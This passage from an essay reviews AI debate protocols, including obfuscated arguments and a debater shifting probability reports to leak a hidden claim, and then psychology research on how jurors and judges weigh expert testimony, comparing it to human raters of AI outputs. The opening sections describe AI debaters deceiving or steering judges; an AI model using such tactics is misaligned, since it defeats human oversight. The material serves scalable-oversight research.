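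The obfuscated arguments problem is a more general version of this difficulty. A dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw neither side can locate, which makes lying easier than refuting the lie. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 equally plausible steps, exactly one of which is false. Bob may be right that the conclusion is false, but if the judge asks him for the bad step, he will name a sound one 99 times out of 100. The judge will check it, find nothing wrong and side with Alice.

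In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate as a reply. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The estimator can therefore express doubt without naming the false step. Holland, Zhu and Xue explain in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that the protocol ensures an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, if certain stability assumptions hold.

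Roughly, an argument is stable if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Many long arguments aren't stable. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be true, its conclusion has a 37% chance of being true. If each step is 99.9% likely, that chance is 90%. Few people could tell whether a step in a scientific argument is 99% or 99.9% likely, so the protocol solves the problem only for arguments that don't depend on such small differences.

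### When every statement is true

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can influence the judge in other ways. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often win with any of many true arguments, and can choose among them for its own purposes. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, the debater who is right can select evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Its opponent gains nothing by contesting that suggestion, because the judge is deciding only whether the bridge is unsafe.

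The paper is motivated by the concern that framing can mislead people, but its theorems address a narrower problem. In the model, one debater reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the other can challenge a report, which the judge then checks by sampling. Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors. The first debater can exploit this by shifting every report slightly upwards if some hidden claim is true and slightly downwards if it is false. If the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is larger for computations that are more sensitive to error, the debater wins about as often as it would without the shift. Over T steps, the information the debate reveals about the hidden claim grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off.

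This leak can be slow. The theorem requires d to be at least 150, which keeps Δ below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The result also measures only how much information the debate contains about the hidden claim, not whether a human judge would notice that information or come to believe something false.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way. Checking W steps together exposes shifts of about 1/(d√W) but gives the judge more work. Under this rule, a debater who reports honestly on a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while one who uses a detectable shift wins less than 1% of the time. The check works because the judge can average numerical reports and compare them with samples. For the bridge, the judge would need some standard for which true facts a fair debater would have mentioned,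 and in what order.

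## Whether jurors weigh credentials and confidence or content

Brewer expects jurors who can't follow the science to go by an expert's credentials, reputation and demeanour, but the economic models of competition assume that jurors can tell what each fact is worth once they see it. Psychologists have tested which description is more accurate, mostly by giving mock jurors the same evidence and varying the expert's background or manner.

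Many of these experiments start from the theory that people fall back on peripheral cues when they lack the motive or the ability to weigh the arguments. In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the effect of motive by having participants listen to a case for compulsory final-year exams, supposedly prepared by either a national commission on higher education or a high-school class. The commission's name swayed listeners who had no stake in the matter, while those with a stake relied on the quality of the arguments.

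### Credentials in a trial about PCBs

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) studied jurors' ability to assess testimony rather than their motivation, because jurors usually want to reach a fair verdict. They paid 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, to watch an hour-long video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. The company did not dispute that he had been exposed to them, so the verdict depended on whether they had caused his illness. A professor of biochemistry testified for the worker and a professor of epidemiology for the company.

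The researchers varied the biochemist's credentials and his language. His strong credentials were degrees from prestigious universities, 45 published articles on cancer and the editorship of a biology journal. His modest ones were degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer publications. He testified either in plain words such as "liver disease" or in technical ones such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed equivalent information. The company's expert always had strong credentials and used technical language.

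| Biochemist's language and credentials | Jurors | Found for the worker | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, strong | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Technical, modest | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Plain, strong | 14 | 64% | 53% |
| Plain, modest | 12 | 83% | 70% |

When the testimony was technical, strong credentials nearly doubled jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs were to blame. When the testimony was plain, the expert with modest credentials was somewhat more persuasive, but not significantly so. The effect of credentials depended on the language, as the researchers had predicted (p < 0.001 for the probability estimates).

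The verdicts are weaker evidence than Cooper and colleagues suggest. For technical testimony, the percentages correspond to 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. The paper reports p = 0.001 for that difference, but the test it names gives about 0.18 on these counts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also assigned people to versions in 19 small groups but analysed them as 54 independent individuals, even though a distraction in one session could have affected several results. The video left out cross-examination, and the jurors did not deliberate.

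The experiment also cannot show that jurors who heard plain testimony judged it on its merits, because its merits never varied. The researchers inferred that they did because the expert's credentials had no effect on them. The jurors' test scores cast some doubt on the researchers' explanation for the technical version, that jurors couldn't follow it. On average, jurors answered 7.27 of 10 true-or-false questions correctly, when guessing would have scored about 5, and those who heard technical testimony did no worse than the others. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference, as the researchers thought, or the technical wording may have been easier to follow than they supposed.

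The expert with strong credentials was more persuasive when he was harder to understand. But in a 1995 statement from the National Science Foundation, which funded the research, team member Joan Hall said the most effective expert had strong credentials and used simple language. She may have been drawing on the project's other experiments and focus groups, but in this experiment that combination did about as well as modest credentials with technical language.

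Technical language also helped in an experiment by Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001), *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*. They gave 120 mock jurors a civil trial in which the evidence either clearly favoured the plaintiffs or was ambiguous. Verdicts favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clear and the experts presented it in technical language. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, Diamond and Casper compared a statistical model with a more concrete yardstick in a price-fixing case and concluded that complex expert testimony did not overpower the jurors.

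### Experts who look like hired guns

Some cues make an expert less persuasive. In *Hired Gun Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) ran three experiments on how an expert's fee affects jurors. The first varied the fee and the expert's credentials, the second varied the fee and how often he had testified, and the third compared plain with complex testimony. Jurors did not like or believe experts who earned high fees and testified often, and they were most likely to react this way when the testimony was complex.

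Goldman lists a large fee among the signs of bias, so jurors have reason to consider it. But they can't determine from the fee whether this expert's testimony is wrong. An expert may appear in court often because he says whatever his clients want or because he explains a difficult subject well. Jurors can look for signs of bias in the testimony itself if they can follow it. Otherwise, they have only the fee to go by.

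### Confidence and certainty

Lawyers look for experts who will take a firm position, according to the survey figures that Judge Kaplan published. In *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009) tested how confident an expert should appear by showing 300 undergraduates a scripted video of an expert who displayed low, medium or high confidence. The researchers treated a quivering voice and fixed eye contact as signs of low confidence. The students found the medium-confidence expert the most credible, the high-confidence expert less credible, and the low-confidence expert the least credible.

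An expert's certainty about the conclusion can have a much larger effect. *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016) describes three experiments using two filmed trials, a rape case involving a bite mark and an attempted murder case involving fingerprints. After online tests with 904 people, 876 others watched the films in person and deliberated in groups of six to eight. In one experiment, the forensic expert said either that the defendant was definitely the source of the mark or only that the mark was "consistent" with him. Individual jurors were more than three times as likely to reach a guilty verdict when the expert was certain.

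This result reflects more than tone, because "definitely his" is a stronger claim than "consistent with him", and jurors who believe it should convict more often. The danger is that an expert can make the stronger claim without stronger evidence. The jurors also gave little weight at first to forensic evidence that pointed towards innocence, but after deliberating they gave it nearly as much weight as the expert's certainty.

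In another of the experiments, the expert conceded that forensic identifications can be wrong. This reduced jurors' confidence in the bite-mark evidence but led them to see the fingerprint evidence as slightly stronger. Schweitzer thinks the difference comes from what people already believed about the two techniques. If so, admitting the possibility of error does less to reduce jurors' confidence when they already trust the field.

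### When a better expert makes no difference to the decision

An expert's greater knowledge can impress jurors without changing their decisions. Parrott and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, showed 136 students a five-minute sentencing hearing in which a psychologist testified that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. In the high-knowledge version, the psychologist had better credentials, gave clearer testimony and knew the case better. Students rated the psychologist's knowledge 39.8 out of 50 in this version and 36.0 in the low-knowledge version, and the manipulation accounted for about 4% of the variation in their ratings. The manipulation had no significant effect on whether students agreed with the psychologist or whether they favoured death or life imprisonment.

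The students also liked the more knowledgeable expert less, rating that expert 35.6 for likeability and the other 39.6. This difference (p = 0.020) misses the stricter threshold of 0.01 the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons. The researchers also had the more knowledgeable expert claim never to have been wrong, as far as the expert knew, so the students may have been reacting to arrogance.

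Parrott and colleagues call the lack of an effect on decisions potentially good news, because jurors are supposed to decide on the substance of the testimony. But an expert who knows the case better is more likely to be right about it, so a juror who ignores that knowledge is ignoring useful evidence. The researchers suggest that jurors may assume any expert the court accepts knows enough. The hearing had only one expert, so the students could not compare the psychologist with another.

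Lee and colleagues also suggest that jurors apply such a threshold. In their experiment, 131 mock jurors heard from a forensic accountant who was a certified public accountant or had a PhD, with or without teaching experience. Neither difference significantly changed how credible the jurors found the expert or how much they relied on the testimony. This is compatible with the Princeton result, because jurors may well consider both qualifications good, while a famous university clearly outranks an obscure college. A study of this size could also easily miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation.

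### Satisfying explanations

Experts with impressive degrees are often also older, more experienced and in better jobs, so it is hard to tell which of these jurors are responding to. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, separated some of these factors in three online experiments with 1,853 mock jurors. Participants read about a murder trial in which an expert with either a bachelor's degree or a PhD testified that DNA on the victim's car door came from the defendant. In the first two experiments, the researchers also varied whether the expert had collected and processed the DNA or only supervised the laboratory.

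In all three experiments, jurors rated the expert with the PhD as having more expertise, but the degree explained only about 1% or 2% of the variation in those ratings and had no significant effect on verdicts. In the first experiment, jurors were more likely to convict when the expert had worked more directly with the evidence, but the second experiment did not replicate this. The expert's gender, which the researchers varied in the second and third experiments, did not affect verdicts.

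The first experiment also included an expert hired to review the laboratory's report, and Gittings and colleagues found no difference between him and the other experts with PhDs. This is only weak evidence against the hired-gun effect, because his description didn't mention a high fee or frequent court appearances.

In all three experiments, jurors who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to vote guilty, the verdict the expert's testimony supported. Each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.88 in the first experiment, 1.53 in the second and 1.44 in the third. An odds ratio of 1.88 raises a juror's chance of convicting from 50% to about 65%.

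These figures don't show that a better explanation caused more convictions. Jurors gave their verdicts before they rated the explanation, and those who had just voted to convict had a reason to speak well of the expert who supported that decision. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore gave some jurors a clear, confident explanation and others a hesitant one with "like" scattered through it. Both versions gave the same conclusion and basis for it.

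The clear version raised average satisfaction from 5.67 to 6.06 and made the expert seem more knowledgeable, but it had no significant overall effect on verdicts. Gittings and colleagues suggest that satisfaction reflects the content of the testimony, because the expert's background mostly didn't affect it. But this experiment raised satisfaction by changing only the delivery, so satisfaction can also respond to a peripheral cue. Jurors who find an explanation satisfying may not have understood it or checked whether it is correct.

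### Why effects on ratings can disappear from verdicts

A cue can clearly change ratings but change verdicts too little for an experiment to detect. In the third experiment, the clear explanation raised perceived expertise by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. Each additional point of perceived expertise was associated with a 0.32 increase in the log odds of a guilty verdict. Multiplying the two gives a 0.11 increase in log odds, which would raise a 50% chance of conviction to about 53%.

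Researchers would need roughly 5,000 jurors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and this experiment had 738 in total. Even 53% may be too high, because the link between perceived expertise and verdicts is again only a correlation. Still, the experiment can't rule out an effect that would change the outcome of a few close cases in every hundred.

Forensic testimony shows a similar gap. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, Koehler and colleagues (2016) found that an examiner's background and experience had a strong and consistent effect on how jurors rated the evidence, while the sophistication of the technology had no effect. Scientific testing of the method, which ought to matter most, affected ratings online but not in the realistic simulation. Schweitzer, writing about what appears to be the same project, reports that the examiner's experience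 did not directly influence verdicts, although jurors' view of the forensic evidence was the main predictor of how they voted. The preference for experience worries him because research in many fields links experience to confidence but generally not to accuracy.

### What real jurors say they considered

Studies of mock jurors can't show how people weigh an expert during days of real testimony with someone's money at stake. In *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, Ivković and Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors who had served in seven civil trials and found that they considered both the expert and the content of the testimony. This contradicts the simplest version of Brewer's description, in which jurors consider only the expert.

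Unlike the Princeton participants, these jurors had heard lawyers examine the experts and had discussed the case with one another. They had also seen the testimony alongside everything else in the trial. An experiment that varies only an expert's credentials can show that credentials matter, but not how much attention jurors pay to the rest of the case.

The interviews have the opposite weakness, because jurors can report only the reasons they are aware of and willing to admit. A juror swayed by a professor's famous university might honestly say that the explanation made sense, because the university's name did make it seem more sensible. In the second of three experiments by Gittings and colleagues, jurors found the same explanation more satisfying when the expert had a PhD, although this did not happen in the other two. An interviewer who heard a juror praise the explanation could not tell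 whether the degree had contributed.

### When cues displace content

Researchers can tell whether a cue displaces content only by varying both. Suppose jurors rate sound testimony 8 out of 10 and unsound testimony 3 when an unknown expert gives it. If a famous expert raises those ratings to 9 and 4, jurors still distinguish sound from unsound testimony as well as before, so his fame has only supplemented the content. If he raises them to 9 and 8, the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 1, so his fame has largely displaced the content.

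Few of these experiments varied both, and those that did give some support to the milder interpretation. Schweitzer found that the expert's experience mattered more when scientists had validated the technique. But validation made no overall difference to his jurors, so this result hardly shows that they were judging the science well. According to Gittings and colleagues, *Influence of expert degree and scientific validity of testimony* (Flick, Smith and Kimberly Schweitzer, 2022), a mock civil trial with 273 participants, also found that signs of expertise carried more weight when the evidence was of high quality.

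Jurors seem most likely to judge experts by status or pay instead of content when the testimony is hard to follow and the experts differ conspicuously in status or pay, as in the experiments by Cooper and his colleagues. They are less likely to do so when they can follow the evidence, or when both experts' credentials seem good enough, which is often true of experts whom lawyers have chosen. When the credentials are similar, jurors have to go by the content, the delivery and how certain each expert claims to be. An expert can overstate that certainty without changing anything else in the testimony.

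Deliberation may shift jurors back towards content, but only if one of them can point out what the others missed. In Schweitzer's trials, jurors could raise the exculpatory evidence without any scientific training, and deliberation nearly restored its weight. Deliberation did not remove their preference for the more experienced expert.

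## Whether jurors and judges notice flawed science

To test whether jurors notice that an expert's study was badly done, psychologists vary the study itself, because varying the expert's degrees or manner can't show this. All the mock jurors read or watch the same trial, but some learn of a sound study and others learn of the same study with one flaw that undermines its conclusion. If jurors understand the flaw, those who learn of the flawed study should trust it less than the others trust the sound one.

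Suppose a driver crashes after taking a cold medicine and sues its maker for not warning that it slows reactions. Her expert randomly assigned 200 volunteers to take either the medicine or a dummy pill. An assistant who didn't know which one each volunteer had taken then timed their braking in a driving simulator, and the medicine group took longer to brake. The expert could have spoiled this study in several ways.

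| Flaw | What the expert does instead | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control group | Gives all 200 volunteers the medicine | Nobody knows how fast they would have braked without it |
| Confound | Tests the medicine group at midnight and the dummy-pill group in the morning | Tiredness could explain the difference |
| Experimenter bias | Tells the assistant who took the medicine and what result to expect | The assistant may treat or time the groups differently |
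| Invalid measure | Counts yawns instead of timing the braking | Yawning may have little to do with braking speed |
| Unreliable measure | Uses a simulator that gives the same driver very different times on each try | One driver's time is a poor guide to how fast she usually brakes |

Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Daubert* requires judges to assess whether scientific evidence is reliable, but the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera notes in *Expert Evidence*, a summary of her laboratory's work, that the justices meant "valid."

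### Which flaws mock jurors noticed

In *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) tested whether people notice an invalid measure. Their participants, whom Hans identifies as university students, decided a lawsuit over a hostile work environment. The researchers varied whether the expert's study used a valid measure, whether other scientists generally accepted the research, and whether its setting and participants resembled real life. Acceptance and realism influenced how valid the students thought the testimony was, but the validity of the measure did not.

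The researchers treat acceptance and realism as cues, but a sensible juror could give weight to both. A study of office workers is a better guide to office behavior than a study of students, and Cheng would have jurors rely entirely on acceptance by scientists. The worrying result is that the students' ratings were no different when the measure was invalid.

McAuliff (2000), in *Juror need for cognition and sensitivity to methodological flaws in expert evidence*, ran two experiments with people who had reported for jury duty in South Florida. They read a 15-page summary of a lawsuit in which the expert had studied how sexualised material affects men's behaviour towards women. In one, 252 jurors read about a version of the study that was sound, contained a confound or allowed for experimenter bias. They did not distinguish between these versions, and they gave no more credit to a large sample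 than to a small one.

In the other experiment, 162 jurors read about a study that either was sound or lacked a proper control group. Their responses depended on their need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Jurors high in need for cognition rated the sound study more favourably than the flawed one and found the defendant liable more often after reading it. Those low in it responded similarly to both versions. McAuliff and Kovera published an article with the same title and the same pattern of results in 2008.

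This is one of the few experiments in which noticing a flaw clearly affected the verdict. But it doesn't identify a fixed group of capable jurors. The researchers divided their sample at its midpoint, so a juror who counts as high in need for cognition in one sample might count as low in another.

Later experiments found that jurors could notice a missing control group without this division. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) describes one by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009), in which jury-eligible members of the public read about another study of sexualised advertisements. In the sound version, men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements before a woman interviewed them. In the version without a control group, every man saw the sexualised ones. In the confounded version, one woman interviewed all the men who had seen the sexualised advertisements and another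 interviewed the rest, so the change of interviewer might have caused any difference in the men's behaviour. Jurors rated the evidence and the expert lower only when the control group was missing, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth then tested the same three flaws in a criminal case. They gave 223 people in southern California a 16-page summary of a child abuse trial in which a psychologist testified for the defence. He had studied 200 ten-year-olds, who had a medical check-up and then answered questions about it from a researcher posing as a nurse. In the sound version, half of the children heard neutral questions and half heard misleading ones. In the version without a control group, every child heard misleading questions. In the version with the confound, all the neutral questions were about the main events and all the misleading ones were about minor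 details, which might be harder to remember anyway. As before, jurors rated the evidence significantly lower only when the control group was missing, and their verdicts didn't change.

According to Kovera's summary of the research, jurors fail to identify confounds and experimenter bias without help, and those high in need for cognition understand missing control groups better. *Making Science Clear in Court*, her article for the Association for Psychological Science, also lists missing control groups among the flaws that jurors failed to recognise, but the experiments of 2009 and 2010 contradict that broader claim.

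Even the narrower claim is somewhat uncertain. In the 2010 experiment, ratings of the confounded and biased versions did not differ significantly from ratings of either the sound version or the version without a control group. Fewer than 60 jurors read each version, which was enough to detect a medium-sized difference but not a small one, so some jurors may have rated the confounded study slightly lower than they would have rated the sound one.

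Jurors might also be right to penalize a study less for an assistant who knows who took the cold medicine than for a missing control group. If everyone takes the medicine, the study provides almost no evidence about whether it slows people down. If the assistant knows who took it, the result may still be right, particularly if the simulator does the timing. But jurors would be making a mistake if they ignored the assistant's knowledge completely.

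The missing control group may also be easier to notice because more people have heard of control groups. Hans cites a 2024 National Science Foundation report in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group and half could recognise a scientific hypothesis.

In 2019, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera tested whether jurors notice an unreliable measure or experimenter bias. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises their results. In a simulated trial with 192 mock jurors, a psychologist testified about an intelligence test she had given. The test was either highly reliable or less so, and she either had or hadn't expected a particular result. The jurors were largely insensitive to these differences, and cross-examining her about them didn't help. The result for reliability may be partly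 because the flaw was mild. Under cross-examination, the psychologist described the weaker test's reliability as "average", and jurors might reasonably think an average test is good enough.

### Misreading a match probability

In surveys, jurors often name statistics and probabilities among the hardest parts of their task. People commonly struggle to see why small samples are less trustworthy. Suppose the cold medicine does nothing, and each volunteer is equally likely to brake slightly faster or slower after taking it. In a study of 10 people, at least 7 will brake more slowly by luck about 17% of the time. In a study of 100, at least 70 will do so about once in 25,000 studies. A result of 70% is therefore weak evidence in the small study and very strong evidence in the large one. Chorn and Kovera review earlier research which found that people did not recognise this difference without instruction.

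People make a more dangerous mistake with DNA evidence. When DNA from a crime scene matches the defendant's, the expert usually reports a random match probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person would match too. Hans explains that if this probability is 1%, people tend to conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy.

Suppose a burglar leaves blood on a broken window, and 10,000 innocent people in the area could have done so just as easily. If 1% of people match, about 100 innocent people match as well as the burglar. Police who found the defendant only by testing people until someone matched have found one of about 101 matching people, so the chance that the blood is his is about 1%. If the laboratory makes no mistakes, the general rule is

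odds after the match = odds before the match × (1 / random match probability).

Here the odds start at 1 to 10,000, and the match multiplies them by 100, which makes them 1 to 100. Now suppose a witness had seen the defendant's van outside the house, and a juror put the chance that the blood was his at 20% before hearing about the DNA. The odds then start at 1 to 4 and rise to 25 to 1, or about 96%. The answer is 99% only if the juror started at 50%, which jurors who commit the fallacy in effect assume, whatever the other evidence. The calculation also covers only whose blood it is, and a defendant may have an innocent explanation for leaving it there.

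A defence lawyer can encourage the opposite mistake by arguing that the match is worthless because so many other people would match. The match multiplied the odds that the blood was the defendant's by 100, which is weak evidence on its own but powerful when there is other evidence against him.

According to Hans, people find a match more impressive when an expert gives the probability as 0.001 than when the expert says that 1 person in 1,000 would match, although the two are identical. She suggests that people who hear the second version may focus on the "1" and neglect the 1,000.

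Hans reports that jurors do distinguish rarer matches from more common ones, though. In a mock jury experiment by Schklar and Diamond (1999), the weight people gave to a DNA match also depended on their beliefs about laboratory errors and tampering. This can be sensible. If a random match has a probability of one in a billion but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 tests, the risk of a false match is about one in 1,000. A juror who considers only the one-in-a-billion figure will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

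### Whether judges do better

Judges can exclude studies whose flaws jurors might miss, but few judges are trained to find those flaws. Hans cites a study by Christa Laser in which 7.35% of federal judges had majored in science or technology at college. McAuliff and Duckworth cite research from 1988 which found that law students' statistical and methodological reasoning did not improve during their studies. Yet nearly 80% of judges who answered a survey in three states said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them.

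Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state judges about the *Daubert* factors in *Asking the gatekeepers*. One factor is whether a claim is falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show it is wrong. The claim that a medicine slows braking is falsifiable, because drivers might brake just as quickly after taking it. Only 5% of the judges showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% did so for a method's error rate. The judges still strongly supported their role as gatekeepers, and they gave more weight to general acceptance, the old *Frye* test, than to the other factors.

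A judge who can't explain falsifiability might still recognise a bad study, so planting flaws in a study and seeing whether judges notice them is a fairer test. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida state judges the facts of a harassment case and a description of the expert's proposed testimony. McAuliff and Duckworth report how many judges would have admitted each version of the testimony.

| Study behind the testimony | Judges who would admit it |
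|---|---|
| Sound | 17% |
| Missing control group | 11% |
| Confound | 17% |
| Experimenter bias | 24% |

The judges were strict, but they showed general scepticism instead of sensitivity, because they were no more likely to admit the sound study than the flawed ones. If lawyers offered them 100 sound studies and 100 flawed ones, with the flawed ones divided equally among the three flaws, the judges would admit about 17 of each, so half of the studies that reached the jury would still be flawed.

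A judge might exclude testimony for reasons unrelated to its scientific quality. For example, a judge who thinks a study of advertisements has no bearing on the plaintiff's workplace needn't ask about its control group. This could explain some of the low admission rates. But the judges also had to justify their decisions, and Chorn and Kovera note that the judges very rarely mentioned the planted flaw.

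When Chorn and Kovera gave 111 judges a summary of the testimony about the intelligence test, most of them admitted it. Neither the test's reliability nor the psychologist's expectations influenced their decisions or their ratings of the testimony's scientific quality. Judges excluded most testimony in one of the two studies and admitted most of it in the other, but in neither study did they distinguish sound testimony from flawed testimony.

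Judges may also find flaws more easily in research they disagree with. In a 1999 study that Hans describes, law students and state judges rated social science evidence about the death penalty higher when the results matched their own views. More scientific knowledge might not solve this problem. In another study she cites, more scientifically literate people were also more biased when they evaluated information about climate change.

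Unlike these participants, real judges receive arguments from both sides and can hold a hearing. Whether this improves their decisions depends on whether lawyers object more often to bad science than to good. In a 2002 study by Kovera, Melissa Russano and McAuliff, 95% of lawyers said they would move to exclude the opposing expert, whatever the quality of the study, so a judge would learn little from the objection itself. The lawyers rarely planned to cross-examine on the planted flaw, and according to the Association for Psychological Science article, they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. The 95 lawyers whom Chorn and Kovera tested did rate the less reliable intelligence test lower, but they were no more likely to try to exclude it.

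Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony in Federal Civil Trials*, compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998 and also surveyed lawyers. They found that judges had become stricter since *Daubert*: they were more likely to scrutinise expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it. This may be only general scepticism, and it doesn't show that judges had become better at telling good science from bad.

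Weak screening may even make jurors less careful. Chorn and Kovera cite evidence that mock jurors criticise research less when they meet it in a trial than elsewhere, possibly because they assume that anything a court admits must be valid. A judge, meanwhile, may admit a doubtful study because they expect the jury to notice its flaws, so each could be relying on a check that the other hasn't made.

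### Seeing a flaw, understanding it and acting on it

A juror who fails to penalise a flawed study may have missed the relevant detail, seen it without realising why it mattered, or understood why it mattered but still not changed the verdict. These failures call for different remedies. Pointing out the midnight tests would help a juror who had missed them, but a juror who had read the times and thought nothing of them would need to learn why the time of a test could affect braking.

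McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment provides some of the best evidence for telling these failures apart, because the researchers also asked jurors what the study had involved. Of those who read the confounded version, 86% correctly reported that only the children who heard misleading questions had answered questions about minor details. Of those who read the biased version, 90% knew that the interviewer had been told the study's purpose and expected results. Most jurors had therefore taken in the facts that made the study unreliable, but didn't rate it significantly lower.

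This suggests that they mainly struggled to understand what those facts meant. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the questions offered only two answers and drew attention to the relevant detail, so a juror might answer correctly without having thought about it while reading. Still, jurors in Chorn and Kovera's trial simulation did little better when the expert explicitly admitted under cross-examination that her expectations could have made the test invalid.

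People who notice a flaw may still not act on it. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) gave laypeople and people with doctorates short criminal cases online. In one, a boy told police that his father was involved in drug dealing, and the father's lawyer cited research showing that suggestive questions can distort memory. The research had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. In the paper's first study, laypeople's average confidence in the cited research was 53 out of 100 when the sample was small and 68 when it was large. For people with doctorates, the averages were 43 and 70.

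Participants had first read a glossary of research terms and answered questions to show they understood it. This may be why the laypeople responded to sample size when McAuliff's jurors had not, although the difference between 10 and 1,000 people is also easy to notice. Even with the glossary, laypeople had no more confidence in a replication, which repeats an earlier study, or in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, than in a single original study. People with doctorates had more confidence in both than in a single study. Neither group had significantly more confidence in research when the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

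None of these features reliably changed how guilty participants thought the suspect was, though in a few comparisons the evidence was too weak to rule out an effect. Participants who trusted the research more were no more inclined to think the suspect innocent. Wiechert and colleagues conclude that recognising good methods may not be enough to change decisions.

A less discouraging explanation is that most people may already believe leading questions can mislead a witness, in which case a larger study gives them little reason to change their minds about this boy. The experiment also had no group that saw the cases without research, so it can't show whether the research affected views of guilt at all. If participants gave it almost no weight, its quality could hardly matter. The same caution applies to the verdicts in the planted-flaw experiments, because the expert's study was only one part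 of each case. The jurors high in need for cognition in McAuliff's experiment show that people's judgments of quality can sometimes affect their verdicts.

A juror who distrusts a study must still work out how much this should affect the verdict, whereas people who rate AI outputs can often just choose the answer they think is better. In paired ratings, raters who recognise a flaw are therefore probably more likely than jurors to act on it, although they may still forgive it if the rest of the answer is impressive.

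A rater's failure to understand the flaw is harder to prevent. Suppose a language model cites the cold-medicine study and accurately states that one group drove at midnight and the other in the morning. A rater can read and remember both facts and still approve the conclusion. Asking the model to disclose more details won't help a rater who doesn't see what they imply.

People with doctorates recognised more signs of quality than laypeople did, so better-qualified raters should help where they exist. Jurors most readily noticed a missing control group, a flaw that many people have learned about. A superhuman output could contain a kind of mistake that no rater has learned to recognise, and raters might approve the output even if they had every fact needed to expose the mistake.

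## Cross-examination, opposing experts and neutral experts

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told trial judges to screen scientific evidence, but expected other safeguards to limit the damage if weak science still reached a jury. Kovera lists three in her article for the Association for Psychological Science: cross-examination, contrary evidence such as an opposing expert's testimony, and the judge's instructions on the burden of proof. If the justices were right, it matters less that jurors miss many flaws on their own, because somebody in the courtroom will point them out.

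Psychologists have added cross-examination and opposing experts to planted-flaw experiments to test whether these safeguards make jurors more sensitive to the flaws or only more sceptical of expert testimony in general.

### What cross-examination adds

In their 1999 experiment on the hostile work environment case, Kovera and colleagues found that cross-examination did not make participants more sensitive to the quality of the expert's research. Men who heard the expert were still more likely to find the workplace hostile than men who did not, but the testimony did not change women's decisions.

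Cross-examination has worked better when the flaw was a missing control group. Kovera's article describes a 2015 experiment in which she and Jacqueline Austin found that scientifically informed questions helped jurors recognise this flaw. The same approach failed in their scripted 2019 trial about an intelligence test, even though the psychologist explained that a good test must be both valid and reliable, then applied both ideas to her own test under cross-examination. In a passage quoted by Palo Alto University, the researchers accept that their questions may have been ineffective but say it is unclear what else a lawyer could have included.

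Cross-examination therefore seems to help most with a flaw that some jurors notice anyway. It may help even less in real trials, because psychologists who knew about the flaw wrote these questions, whereas the lawyers in Kovera's earlier survey rarely planned to ask about it.

Jurors may find it easier to compare two experts than to assess one. The Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) summarises an experiment by Jessica Salerno and Michelle McCauley (2009) in which 55 students listened to a civil trial with one high-quality and one low-quality expert. Half the students heard both experts cross-examined, and all 55 rated the defendant's culpability before and after deliberating.

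Deliberation moved the ratings towards the better expert's side, particularly among students low in need for cognition. This difference between students was larger without cross-examination. Cross-examination worked by changing students' view of the weaker expert, with little effect on their view of the better one. This sensitivity to the experts' quality is the most encouraging result for Wigmore's description of cross-examination as the "greatest legal engine". But the result needs a larger replication, because 55 students make up only a few juries and members of the same jury influence one another.

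A lawyer can also attack how an expert reached a conclusion instead of the study behind it. Thompson and Scurich (2019) tested this on jurors at a county courthouse in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*. Jurors found a forensic dentist less credible in versions of the case where the lawyer questioned him about the subjectivity of his interpretations and about irrelevant information that might have biased him. They had good reason to, but an expert who has heard irrelevant details may still have identified the right person. Lower credibility alone doesn't show that jurors became better at telling whether he was right.

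### When a second expert explains the flaw

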